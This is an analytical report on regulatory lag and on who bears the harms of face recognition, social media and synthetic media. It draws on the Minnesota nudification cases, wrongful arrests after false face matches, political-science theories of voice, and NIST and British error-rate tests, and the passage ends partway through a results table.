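# Who bears the costs when AI and digital technology are deployed before the rules: evidence from face recognition, social media and synthetic media

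## Why rules arrive after deployment, and who has a say in them

Regulatory lag is the time between a technology's wide use and the enforcement of binding rules on its makers and users. Face recognition, social media and synthetic media (images, audio and video that software generates or alters) all came into wide use before lawmakers had written much about them, and some people were harmed in the meantime. Cost bearers are the people or groups harmed in this way, including people who never used the technology. Researchers disagree about why the lag exists and whether it most harms people with little political voice, meaning little practical ability to influence the rules.

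Two cases from Minnesota differ mainly in whether a law already applied. Molly Kelley was one of about 80 women whose photographs one man turned into sexual images with AI software. Route Fifty's *Minnesota passes the nation's first ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) reports that he kept the images on his own computer, so laws against sharing them did not apply. Kelley saw no sign of ill intent, which ruled out the state's "revenge porn" law, and possessing the images was no crime because all the women were adults. She found no law under which she could sue. In the other case, investigators say, a school lunch monitor used AI to make pornographic images from photographs of children he had met through his work. Dropbox, the storage company, sent in a tip in January 2025, and local police arrested him and found more than 690 altered images of at least 91 children, according to CBS News' *Minnesota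 Gov. Walz signs first-of-its-kind law*. The existing law on child sexual images did not prevent these images, but it gave police grounds to arrest him, so the children had better legal protection than the women even though they could not vote.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the statutes, regulations and court rulings that govern it. *Larry Downes, The Laws of Disruption* (Selby, 2010) retells an early version of this complaint from the late 1800s, when a lawyer for shippers fighting the Great Northern Railroad told the US Supreme Court that law must adapt to new technology or eventually collapse. Downes, a business writer and consultant, summed up the idea in what he called the Law of Disruption: "Social, political, and economic systems change incrementally, but technology changes exponentially."

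The law professor Gary Marchant gave two reasons why rules lag behind technology. The first is that many statutes are written as if the world will not change. In 1990 the US Congress tied a rising scale of clean-air requirements to one particular ozone standard, although the same statute required regulators to review that standard every five years. The regulators changed it in 1997, and litigation followed. The second is that the institutions able to fix such statutes have themselves slowed down. Legislatures may return to a subject only after a crisis, and agencies must produce more and more analysis before they can issue a regulation. Courts are slow too. In 2001, an appeals court reviewing Microsoft's conduct from six years earlier remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry."

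People draw opposite lessons from this difference in speed. Marchant wanted law that could adapt more quickly. By Selby's account, Downes distrusts government regulation and would give individuals a few online protections but otherwise leave the internet alone. He also suggested that people might buy or sell their right to privacy. The pacing problem therefore doesn't support any policy without a further premise about who suffers while the law lags behind.

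David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave a different account in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He thought that while a technology is young, people could easily change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." Harms show up only after people have built the technology, sold it and arranged their work and habits around it, and by then many of them have a stake in keeping it.

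Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite this dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. His larger subject was how people usually excluded from decisions could gain some say over technology at the expense of established interests. He also offered ways out of the dilemma that do not depend on predicting the future. For instance, societies can keep several technical options open and choose systems made of many small units over a few huge ones, so that mistakes can still be corrected.

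The dilemma does not hold for every technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of experience and finds whole classes of risk that rich democracies have managed well. One is pollution, where regulators can foresee much of the damage because even a new factory process may emit familiar chemicals. The rules still came late, after millions of dirty cars were already on the road, but control did catch up. Another class includes civil aviation and nuclear power, whose risks have been managed well because a limited number of technically competent organizations run the equipment and engineers can build in layers of backup.

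The article finds that an innovation is hardest to control when its risk depends on how people and institutions respond to it, and when the capability is diffuse and loosely defined. That describes the technologies in this report fairly well. For instance, the harm from a mistaken face match depends largely on what the detective does next.

### Four situations that share one name

"The law hasn't caught up" can refer to at least four different states of affairs, and each has a different remedy.

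In the simplest cases, no law exists. Kelley's was one of these until Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, software that makes a fake nude from an ordinary photograph. The bill passed 65–0 in the state senate and 132–1 in the house, according to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026). The law took effect in August 2026. It fines an AI company $500,000 each time someone uses its nudification technology and lets the people depicted seek damages, as MPR News' *Despite lawsuit, Minnesota's nudification law is in effect* (2026) reports.

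Elsewhere a law exists but exempts the party that a victim would want to sue, as Minnesota's new statute does. According to a summary by the Minnesota House Research Department, the legislature's nonpartisan research staff, the statute does not change Section 230, the federal provision that limits the liability of search engines and social media platforms for what other people post. The statute also covers only claims that arise on or after its effective date, so it does not apply to the images of Kelley and the other women, whose case helped to produce it.

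A third possibility is that a rule exists and nobody enforces it. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a false match, in which face recognition links a photograph to the wrong person. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, the department's own policy treated a match only as an investigative lead, not as proof of identity. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit go forward, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." The judge also declined, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, the doctrine that often shields officials from such suits. If the complaint is accurate, a new statute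 on face recognition would have added little for Osorio, because the detective did not follow the policy that already existed.

Finally, lawmakers may know about a technology and choose not to act. When biologists learned to splice DNA in the 1970s, they met at Asilomar in California and wrote safety guidelines for their own laboratories, which largely headed off national legislation. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay by Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and J. Benjamin Hurlbut in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how the Reagan administration then chose to regulate the products of genetic engineering under existing laws and to leave the process alone. Upstream research stayed almost free of oversight. The Trump administration's main bill of 2025 went further and at one point prohibited state-level AI regulation, until Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of Congress, forced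 the clause out (Parthasarathy 2026, *"Sacrifice subjects" and a proposal for people-first technology regulation*). If the clause had survived, it might well have blocked laws like Minnesota's.

### Whether "lag" hides a choice

Some scholars think the word "lag" is misleading because it makes delay sound like a fact of nature. Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's program in science, technology and society, rejects the idea that law must trail behind science, as Oxford Law Blogs' *Science, Technology and the Law* (2026) reports. In the *CRISPR Democracy* essay, she and her co-authors write that the commercial arrangements around biomedicine "grow out of specific political and legal choices" which hardly anyone has revisited since. Their best evidence that a society can choose otherwise comes from Germany. In 2011 a large minority of the national ethics council wanted to ban the genetic testing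 of embryos before implantation, and parliament then allowed it only under strict conditions.

Joa Rojas, a public administration student, makes the same argument more bluntly in *Why AI’s reckless pursuit of profit threatens Philly*, an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Rojas writes that government is choosing not to intervene in AI and that this inaction is itself a policy. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that once people accept that AI's current path is inevitable and that rules only get in its way, declining to regulate no longer looks like a decision.

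American state lawmakers, however, introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, nearly double the number of the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Mapping AI Policy*. Early rules also have drawbacks. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), published by a Harvard law journal, argues that the instinct to legislate more often than not goes further than is justified. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026), for example, objects that Minnesota's law reaches harmless uses, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued on free-speech grounds. In September, Longworth (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI* that a federal judge had again refused to block the law.

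Much of this dispute depends on what lawmakers knew and when. If they knew about the harm and had a workable rule but declined to pass it, the "lag" was a decision. If the harm was not yet visible, Collingridge's dilemma explains the delay well enough. Rojas offers no evidence on that point, so the piece shows only that people are making the charge. The legislative record is more useful. Survivors in Minnesota began pressing for their bill in early 2025, according to RAINN's *Minnesota Legislature Passes Bill to Ban Nudification Apps* (2026), a press release from the anti-sexual-violence organization. The senate passed it nearly unanimously in April 2026, little more than a year later, which shows that the legislature is not inherently slow.

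The legal scholar Bennett Moses suggests a more modest goal than closing the gap everywhere, which is for the legal system to keep treating different technologies fairly as they change. By that standard, the law fell short in the two Minnesota cases, because the same software did much the same thing to adults and children, but only the children had a law to rely on.

### Five tests of political voice

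To ask whether people with little say bear more of the cost, one needs a way of telling who they are. Five practical tests will do:

- **Vote:** can the person vote for the legislators who could write the rule?
- **Money:** can the person, or close allies, pay for lobbying, donations or experts?
- **Organization:** does a standing group speak for people in this position?
- **Courts:** can the person bring a case, at a bearable cost, before a court with power over the maker or the user?
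- **Press:** do reporters hear of the harm and find it worth a story?

The entries below are rough judgments about a country like the United States. Individuals within each group differ a great deal.

| Group | Vote | Money | Organization | Courts | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | No | Through parents | Strong | Through an adult | High |
| Non-citizens | Rarely | Varies | Varies | Yes, though fear of removal deters | Uneven |
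| People under arrest | Often, in law | Usually little | Weak | Yes, mostly after the harm | Low unless they sue |
| Welfare claimants | Yes | Little | Weak | Yes, slowly | Low until many are affected |
| People abroad | Not in the maker's country | Little there | Weak there | Seldom where the maker is based | Low there |
| Future people | No | No | Only through people now alive | Almost never | Only through people now alive |

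Children cannot vote, but they do well on several of the other tests because adults with votes and lawyers act for them. Welfare claimants can vote, but it helps them little. In 2013, Michigan introduced an automated system called MiDAS to detect unemployment fraud. It flagged 40,000 people, and the state garnished wages and imposed heavy penalties before it became clear that the algorithm was flawed. According to Parthasarathy, redress took nine years, and some of those affected had lost their homes by then. She argues more generally that litigation is expensive, starts only after the damage and is open only to people who can show a direct injury. A right to sue therefore gives people less say than it appears to.

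People can lack a say both in the country that supplies a technology and in their own country, where it is used. CIPIT's *The Ethics and Societal Impact Gap Between Technology and Policy*, from a research center at Strathmore University in Kenya, reports that Ugandan authorities used face recognition supplied by the Chinese company Huawei to track opposition supporters during the 2021 elections, and that Uganda had no comprehensive law on such surveillance. Ugandan protesters have no vote in China, and their own government, which would have to write the rules, is the one using the cameras. However, the evidence is weaker than the claim suggests, because the newspaper investigation that CIPIT cites dates from 2019, before the elections.

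The tests do not include being invited to comment. Jasanoff and her co-authors found that public consultations on new technology tend to be one-off events with a fixed agenda and fail to meaningfully reach poor and excluded people.

Future people fail every test. Some of those who worry most about catastrophic AI risk, meaning mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction, speak partly on behalf of future people. A principle that attention should go to those without a voice therefore does not, on its own, favor present harms over catastrophic ones.

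### The technologies, and the choice of cases

Face recognition software compares a photograph with a database of others and returns the most likely matches. Police use it to identify possible suspects. The press has linked more than a dozen wrongful arrests to it in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026).

Social media platforms host users' posts and use software to choose which ones each user sees. Parthasarathy recounts that in March 2026, juries in California and New Mexico held Meta and YouTube responsible for addiction, depression and other harm to their users. The claim that these platforms harm people on a large scale is statistical, unlike an account of a single wrongful arrest.

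Synthetic media software produces or alters pictures, voices and video of real people. Its best-known harm is the non-consensual intimate image, a sexual image of a real person, genuine or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. One ordinary photograph is often enough to make a synthetic one, so the person depicted may never have used the software.

Examples of regulatory lag harming powerless people are easy to find. Parthasarathy calls such people "sacrifice subjects," after the "sacrifice zones" that Steve Lerner described around heavy industry and military bases. Her examples include job applicants with disabilities whom hiring algorithms reject, Black patients whose lung capacity a biased instrument misjudges, and the people MiDAS flagged. These examples are worth taking seriously, but they include only marginalized people, so they cannot show that being marginalized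 was the reason for the harm. Well-connected people could be harmed at the same rate.

A test of whether protection comes late to people with little political voice should include cases that could count against that thesis. Some should involve people with a strong voice. The clearest example is the Minnesota women, who were adult voters with organized support and press attention. They got a law passed in little more than a year but still had no claim under it for their own images. Other cases should involve people with little voice who were protected from the start, as the Minnesota children were. It also helps to consider rival explanations. For example, aviation is safe partly because its risks are managed by a limited number of well-run organizations, which would be true whether or not passengers had any political influence.

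A second distortion works in the opposite direction, because cases become known mostly through courts and the press, and access to each is one of the tests of voice. Osorio's arrest is on record because he could prove where he had been and then reached a federal court. Someone who accepted a plea bargain after the same kind of false match might never appear in any count.

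## What theories predict about who pays for the delay

The five tests of voice identify people with little say over a rule, but they do not explain why having little say should harm them. Economists and political scientists developed several explanations between the 1960s and 1980, mostly by studying tariffs, lobbies, railways and small-town politics. The explanations differ on who loses, so testing each one requires different evidence.

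### Why a million losers may not organize

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups usually don't act on their shared interests. A new rule is a collective good, meaning that everyone in the group benefits from it, including those who did nothing to get it. Each member therefore does best by letting the others do the work.

Suppose a firm releases a product that costs each of one million people $20, perhaps through small overcharges, and the firm gains $5 million. Joining a campaign against it would take $30 worth of each person's time. Nobody joins, because even certain victory would save each person only $20. The harm continues, although the total loss of $20 million is four times the firm's gain.

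With a $5 cost of joining instead of $30, everyone would come out $15 ahead if they all joined and won. On Olson's reasoning they would still stay home, because one more member hardly changes the result. If each new member raises the chance of winning by one in 10,000, joining is worth a fifth of a cent to someone who has lost $20. A person would need to have lost more than $50,000 for the $5 to be worth spending.

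The number of losers matters more here than the size of the total loss. Suppose the losses again total $20 million and an effective campaign costs $500,000. If ten businesses lose $2 million each, any one of them would profit from funding the whole campaign. Olson called such a group "privileged." If fifty businesses lose $400,000 each, none would pay for the campaign alone, but two could split the bill, and each would notice if the other dropped out. Olson thought the outcome in these "intermediate" groups could go either way. The million people form a "latent" group, which acts only if its members have some incentive besides the shared goal. The firm that gains $5 million is a group of one, so it doesn't depend on others to contribute.

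Latent groups act in response to "selective incentives," rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person joins. The American Medical Association, for example, offered doctors journals and help with malpractice suits, and its lobbying power came as a by-product. Small groups need fewer such incentives. A congressional index of lobbying in the late 1940s listed 1,247 organizations, not counting Indian tribes, and 825 of them represented business. Olson also cited a count of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 of which had fewer than twenty members. Giberson (2010) traces the idea further back, to E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study of tariffs, in which supporters overwhelmed Congress because hardly anyone turned up to oppose them.

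The imbalance persisted. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter on interest groups, uses a 2006 directory to count 13,776 organized interests in Washington. Corporations made up 36 percent of them, and groups for social welfare and the poor made up 1 percent, although the number of such groups had nearly quadrupled since 1981. These counts are a poor measure of influence, however. Olson thought that single industries won favors on narrow matters, but that business as a whole had failed to stop progressive taxation and social-welfare laws.

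His argument is about small stakes spread over many people, and poverty plays little part in it. He closed the book with the "forgotten groups" that suffer in silence, listing migrant farm workers beside taxpayers, consumers and white-collar workers. Taken alone, the theory predicts that nearly everyone loses a little to the well organized, but not that the poor lose more than others.

The theory also needs some adjustment for rare, severe harms. A wrongful arrest harms one person severely, which should give that person a strong reason to act. But the people whom face recognition will misidentify next year cannot organize now, because they do not know who they are. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* uses future victims of gun violence to illustrate the same problem. After a wrongful arrest, the person has good reason to sue but much less reason to campaign for a rule that would protect the next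 person.

The Minnesota campaign against nudification software fits poorly with Olson's theory, because survivors pressed for a statute that gave them no claim over their own images. Olson accepted that altruistic people might act for a group, but he thought this usually mattered little in practice.

### When the unorganized win anyway

Unorganized people do sometimes beat organized ones. In the 1960s the US Congress passed car safety laws over the objections of well-organized businesses. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) explains that the political scientist James Q. Wilson used cases like this to revise the theory. Wilson asked whether a proposed policy's costs would fall on a few people or on many, and whether its benefits would go to a few or to many. The four combinations give four kinds of politics, which he later named in a 1980 book on regulation.

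| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest group politics: unions and employers fight over the definition of unfair labor practices | Entrepreneurial politics: carmakers have to meet safety standards |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: limits on entry protect an industry, and its customers pay higher prices | Majoritarian politics: broad taxes pay for pensions |

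A rule that protects the public from a new technology usually belongs in the entrepreneurial cell, because a few companies would pay for it and fight it, while the people it protects are scattered. Such a rule passes only when someone, often a legislator, takes up the cause of people who will not organize themselves. According to Gustavsson, Wilson thought that these advocates focus on an "evil," preferably one with a particular company or victim attached, and have little incentive to compromise. He also thought that new policies, unlike amendments to old ones, generally need a dramatic event, unusual leadership or a slow change of opinion through the press.

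A group with no votes and no money can still win early protection if its injuries make a vivid and sympathetic story, as sexual images of children do. A man with a criminal record whom police arrest for a crime he didn't commit may get less support. If Wilson is right, press attention should count for more than the other tests of voice, and people may be passed over because the public doesn't much like them.

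The table is hard to use when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall, as is normal with a new technology. DeLong (1982) repeats another scholar's question about this common case in *Models of Regulation*, a review of Wilson's book. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* objects that politics shapes who bears the costs, so the distribution of costs cannot simply explain the politics. Its version of the table sorts policies by which side has organized.

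Gustavsson raises a third difficulty, the choice of baseline. A tax cut for high earners looks like a gift to a few people when compared with the existing tax, and like a smaller burden on them when compared with no tax. The same ambiguity applies to regulatory lag. Before a company releases a product, a rule takes away only profits the company hopes to make. A few years later, the same rule takes away existing revenue and jobs, and perhaps a service that millions of people like. Delay can therefore move an unchanged rule into a harder kind of politics, which gives Collingridge's dilemma a political mechanism.

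### Leaving, complaining and keeping quiet

Olson and Wilson both start from people who want a rule. The economist Albert Hirschman asked what people do when something they rely on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that he started from the Nigerian railways. Businesses with cargo to ship would have complained the loudest about bad service, but they switched to trucks. The government owned the railways, which relied on subsidies, so their managers did not much mind the lost revenue, and the service stayed bad. Hirschman saw a similar danger in public schools when the parents most concerned about quality move their children to private ones. *The Efficacy of Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* quotes his general point that customers "who care most about the quality of the product"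 are likely to leave first.

By the same logic, a parent with time and money can take a child off a social media platform or arrange closer supervision, and then has less reason to press the company for changes. The children who remain lose an advocate. Many of the people harmed cannot leave, because they were never customers. Osorio did not subscribe to the software that misidentified him, and Kelley had never used the program that harmed her. The maker loses no sales when such people are angry, much as the railway managers could ignore departing shippers. These people can only complain, and their complaints have to reach someone who can penalize the maker.

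People who cannot leave sometimes still complain, though. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, tested Hirschman's ideas on tweets to the major US airlines. Passengers tweeted more when quality fell, and the effect was strongest where one airline dominated. But this evidence is about paying customers, whose future business an airline still wants.

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz (1963) examined complaints that people never make in public. They used "nondecision-making" to mean "limiting the scope of actual decision-making to 'safe' issues." Their example came from a study of a small American town, called Springdale in the study. School administrators there had serious grievances, but they kept quiet because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that few professionals held leading posts, and that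 the town settled its affairs by unanimous vote. Their grievances therefore never came to a vote.

A nondecision is different from a government's choice not to act, which Joa Rojas and others allege about AI. When a legislature kills a bill, there is a record of the decision, but a nondecision leaves no such record. *Two Faces of Power* (1962), an earlier article by Bachrach and Baratz, showed how easily a researcher can misread inaction. Robert Dahl had studied politics in New Haven and concluded that a citizens' commission had little power because it never vetoed the mayor's plans. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the commission might have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike.

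Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a nondecision is invisible but held that researchers can observe the grievance and the customs and rules that suppress it. However, silence can also mean that few people were troubled. A convincing case therefore needs a complaint on record, for instance with a helpline, a clinic or a local reporter, followed by a long gap before any official body took it up.

The remedy depends on which of these theories is right. If people are silent because joining takes too much effort or money, a simple, low-cost complaint form or a class action would help them. Either remedy would have done little for the Springdale teachers' superiors, who expected to lose if they spoke.

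### Three predictions

Together, these theories support the claim that people with little political voice are harmed most by the delay, although no single theory includes it. The claim leads to three predictions that evidence could contradict.

**Harm should fall more heavily on people with little voice.** Companies and agencies have less reason to be careful with people who cannot leave, sue or attract reporters. They may also try out risky uses where they expect little resistance. A test should compare rates of harm among people exposed to the technology, because raw counts mostly reflect the size of each group. Equal rates among people with very different amounts of voice would count against the prediction.

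**Their redress comes later and is smaller.** Redress is what a harmed person receives, such as money, a cleared record or a changed practice. Someone without savings may accept a small early settlement, and an isolated claimant has no one to share legal costs with. Researchers can measure the time from harm to payment and the share of the loss the payment covered. They need to include people who received nothing, since an average over successful claimants would hide the worst outcomes. The prediction would fail if claimants with little voice recovered as large a share of their losses as other claimants, and as quickly.

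**Risk agendas mention people with little influence less often.** Bachrach and Baratz's argument suggests that these people's grievances will seldom get onto risk agendas, the lists of dangers that governments, companies and researchers set out to address. A low number of mentions doesn't prove neglect, because a small harm may deserve little attention. A harm is underweighted if it gets less attention than a stated measure, such as the number of people hurt or the severity of the injury, would justify. The prediction fails if attention matches or exceeds that level. Wilson's account gives some reason to expect it to fail for children, whose injuries attract advocates.

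### Rival explanations

Harm may depend only on exposure, so that the heaviest users of a platform suffer most, whether they are rich or poor. If someone who spends five hours a day on an app faces five times the risk of someone who spends one, regardless of income or citizenship, then political voice does not help explain who is harmed. It would count against this explanation if people with equal exposure suffered unequally according to their political voice, or if much of the harm fell on people who never used the technology, as it did in Minnesota.

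People do not always choose their exposure, which complicates the comparison. Police search for faces in the cases they choose to pursue, and only people who claim benefits are subject to an automated welfare system. If people with little say are exposed more because nobody needs their consent, adjusting for exposure removes part of the effect that the researcher wants to measure. A careful study would report the difference with and without the adjustment.

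Another rival explanation is that harm follows older inequalities, whatever the law. Police arrested the wrong people before face recognition existed, and welfare offices wrongly accused claimants before they used algorithms. New tools may harm the same people as the old ones did, in which case closing the legal gap sooner would change little. This explanation overlaps with the thesis about voice, since poverty and discrimination are among the reasons people have little say. Comparing harm before and after a new rule is enforced can distinguish the two. If the difference in harm between groups narrows while incomes and policing stay the same, old inequality cannot be the whole explanation. If the difference stays the same after years of enforcement, that would be considerable evidence for the rival explanation.

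The most serious objection is that delay harms people but rules harm people too. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, is the best-known defender of "permissionless innovation," the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. He would handle most problems as they arise, largely through existing law and the courts. The economist Sam Peltzman produced the classic evidence on the harm caution can do. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, Congress required drugmakers to prove that new drugs worked before selling them. In a 1973 study, Peltzman used data from before the law to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without it. Fewer than half that number appeared, and he concluded that patients lost more from the missing drugs than they gained from avoiding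 ineffective ones.

Officials have little reason to count that loss. DeLong reports, from Wilson's book, that a catastrophe to an official at the US Food and Drug Administration meant deformed babies or approval of a drug that turned out to cause cancer, not the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved. Those patients are a nearly perfect example of Olson's latent group. Most never learn that a treatment was possible, so they cannot sue over its absence or tell a reporter about it. A principle of listening to people with little voice has to include these patients.

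Rules may also favor the industry they govern. The economist George Stigler claimed that regulation as a rule benefits the regulated firms, and *Politics of Unregulation* reports that studies of many programs found large social costs, small public benefits and frequent transfers from the public to a narrow group. Cary Coglianese, in a commentary from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, considers the phrase "as a rule" an exaggeration and notes that Stigler's evidence did not exclude competing explanations. The milder claim that a well-organized firm can shape an early rule to its advantage follows from Wilson's client politics.

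This argument is strong on total costs and benefits but weaker on who bears the costs. A tool that saved a million people $20 each and cost a hundred people $100,000 each would do $20 million of good and $10 million of harm, so a ban would leave society worse off. But the hundred would each lose $100,000 unless someone compensated them. Charging each person who benefits $10 would cover the loss and still leave each of them $10 better off. Permissionless innovation is therefore fair to the people who bear the costs only if redress works, and prediction two is that it works badly for those with little voice. If courts get those people compensated promptly and in full, Thierer's approach has a good answer to the complaint about regulatory lag.

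The argument also depends on the product. Drugs save lives, so a late approval can kill. The 1962 law stopped sales until the maker had proof, but few rules on face recognition, social media or synthetic media work that way. It is hard to name anyone who suffers when a state bans fake nudes of real people. A delayed face search could leave a violent crime unsolved, and that harm may fall on poor neighborhoods. The argument would be weaker if useful products kept arriving at the same pace under early rules, or if the people who waited were mostly well off.

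## Face recognition: error tests and records of wrongful arrest

To test whether people with little political voice suffer more from a technology, researchers need rates of harm. Face recognition comes closer than most technologies to providing them, because government laboratories have measured how often the software mistakes one person for another in different groups. Researchers know much less about what happens when police act on those mistakes. The main US record is a list of fourteen wrongful arrests from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a legal advocacy group.

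### What a police search returns

When a phone checks its owner's face, the software compares two pictures and determines whether they match. Police usually run a one-to-many search. The software compares one photograph, often a frame from a security camera, with every face in a stored collection of mugshots or driver's license pictures, which may contain millions of pictures. It gives each stored face a similarity score and returns the faces with the highest scores.

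*Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two ways to set up a search for the person in a photograph. Police have traditionally had the system return a fixed number of faces, however low their scores. If the person is in the collection, the right face will often be among them. If not, every face returned belongs to someone else. The alternative is to have the system return only faces that score above a threshold, so a search for an absent person usually returns nothing. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches, but it also makes the system miss more of the people who are in the collection.

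Similarity scores can look like stronger evidence than they are. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, obtained a warrant for Robert Dillon after a search returned his face with a similarity score of 93 percent, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. He lived more than 300 miles away. NIST explains that a similarity score is not the probability of a match and that each developer uses its own scale.

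Error rates also depend heavily on the threshold, the similarity score a system requires to report a match. The ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with mugshots and got 28 false matches, disproportionately for people of color. Amazon answered that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 percent, while its documentation recommended 99 percent for police work. The ACLU replied that a police department might also leave the default unchanged. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the test and adds that the make-up of the mugshot collection may have produced some of the racial gap.

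### How small error rates add up

The false match rate is the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold. Even a tiny rate matters because each search makes millions of comparisons. To estimate the number of false matches, NIST multiplies the number of searches for people in each group by the number of that group's faces in the collection and by the group's false match rate, then adds up the results for all groups.

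Suppose a collection holds 8 million faces from a larger group, with a false match rate of 1 in a million, and 2 million from a smaller group, with a rate of 5 in a million. Suppose also that the software never confuses people across the two groups, which is roughly what NIST found for people born in distant regions. Police search for one person from each group, and neither person is in the collection. On average, the search for the person from the larger group returns 8 false matches (8 million × 1 in a million), and the search for the person from the smaller group returns 10 (2 million × 5 in a million). The smaller group accounts for 10 of the 18 false matches, although it makes up a fifth of the faces.

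The result changes a good deal with the other two ingredients:

| Searches for absent people | False matches, larger group | False matches, smaller group | Smaller group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each group | 8 | 10 | 56% |
| One from each group, both at 1 in a million | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Nine from the larger group, one from the smaller | 72 | 10 | 12% |
| One from the larger group, nine from the smaller | 8 | 90 | 92% |

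In the third row the algorithm is as biased as in the first, but a person in the larger group is now more likely to come up by mistake, at 9 in a million against 5 in a million. So the share of victims who belong to a group does not show whether the software is biased against it. The arithmetic also does not hold for search programs that do not make every comparison separately and keep false alarms roughly steady as the collection grows.

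### From Gender Shades to the latest American tests

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the best-known study in this field, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through commercial software that guesses whether a face is male or female. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women and was at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying the person, which is what face recognition does, so these figures don't directly measure false matches. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Microsoft, whose software was among those tested, then balanced its training data and quickly improved its results for darker-skinned women.

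In 2019, NIST published a test of 189 face recognition algorithms, using about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. NIST reported that a majority of the algorithms showed differences between groups.

Better photographs would not remove this gap, because false matches occur even in pristine portraits. Missed matches depend heavily on image quality, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names training data with too few faces from a group as one possible cause of false matches. A 2011 study is consistent with this explanation. It found that algorithms developed in Western countries did better on white faces than on East Asian ones, while algorithms developed in East Asia did the reverse.

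Accuracy has improved since then. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that errors in searches of large mugshot collections fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. The best system missed the right person in about one in 2,000 searches, at a threshold that produced a false match in about one in 300 searches for people who were not in the collection.

Sources differ on the size of the gaps between groups. According to Biometric Update, the top-ranked algorithms show very small differences in the latest NIST benchmarks. But the federation, using NIST's results from March 2025, found that the ten most accurate one-to-one systems produced on average about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The most accurate system's false match rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African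 women over 65.

Both accounts can be right, because the most accurate algorithms do not always have the most even error rates across demographic groups. NIST finds that leading algorithms generally still have uneven error rates, but that some are insensitive to demographics. In one of its examples of one-to-many searches, an algorithm's false alarm rate for any group was at most three times its rate for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. NIST's test collection held over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but that explains only a small part of that gap.

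The federation found that, among eight companies with at least four tested versions, Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced their gaps by race, sex and age over time, while SenseTime's had grown. This shows that large gaps are avoidable. The size of the gaps remains uncertain because NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, and a few mislabeled photographs in one country's files can look like false matches. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a face recognition company, told the federation that the racial gap in practice was a factor of about 1.5. His company sells the product, but he can see results from real use that NIST cannot.

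### What British laboratories found in a police system

British police can use face recognition to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, and they run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the database's software, made by Cognitec, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

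The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided evenly between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose pictures were in the collection and 3,914 for volunteers whose pictures it had left out. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. Thresholds produced larger differences:

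| Group | Right person found, threshold 0.9 | Wrong face returned, threshold 0.8 | Wrong face returned, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 8.4% |

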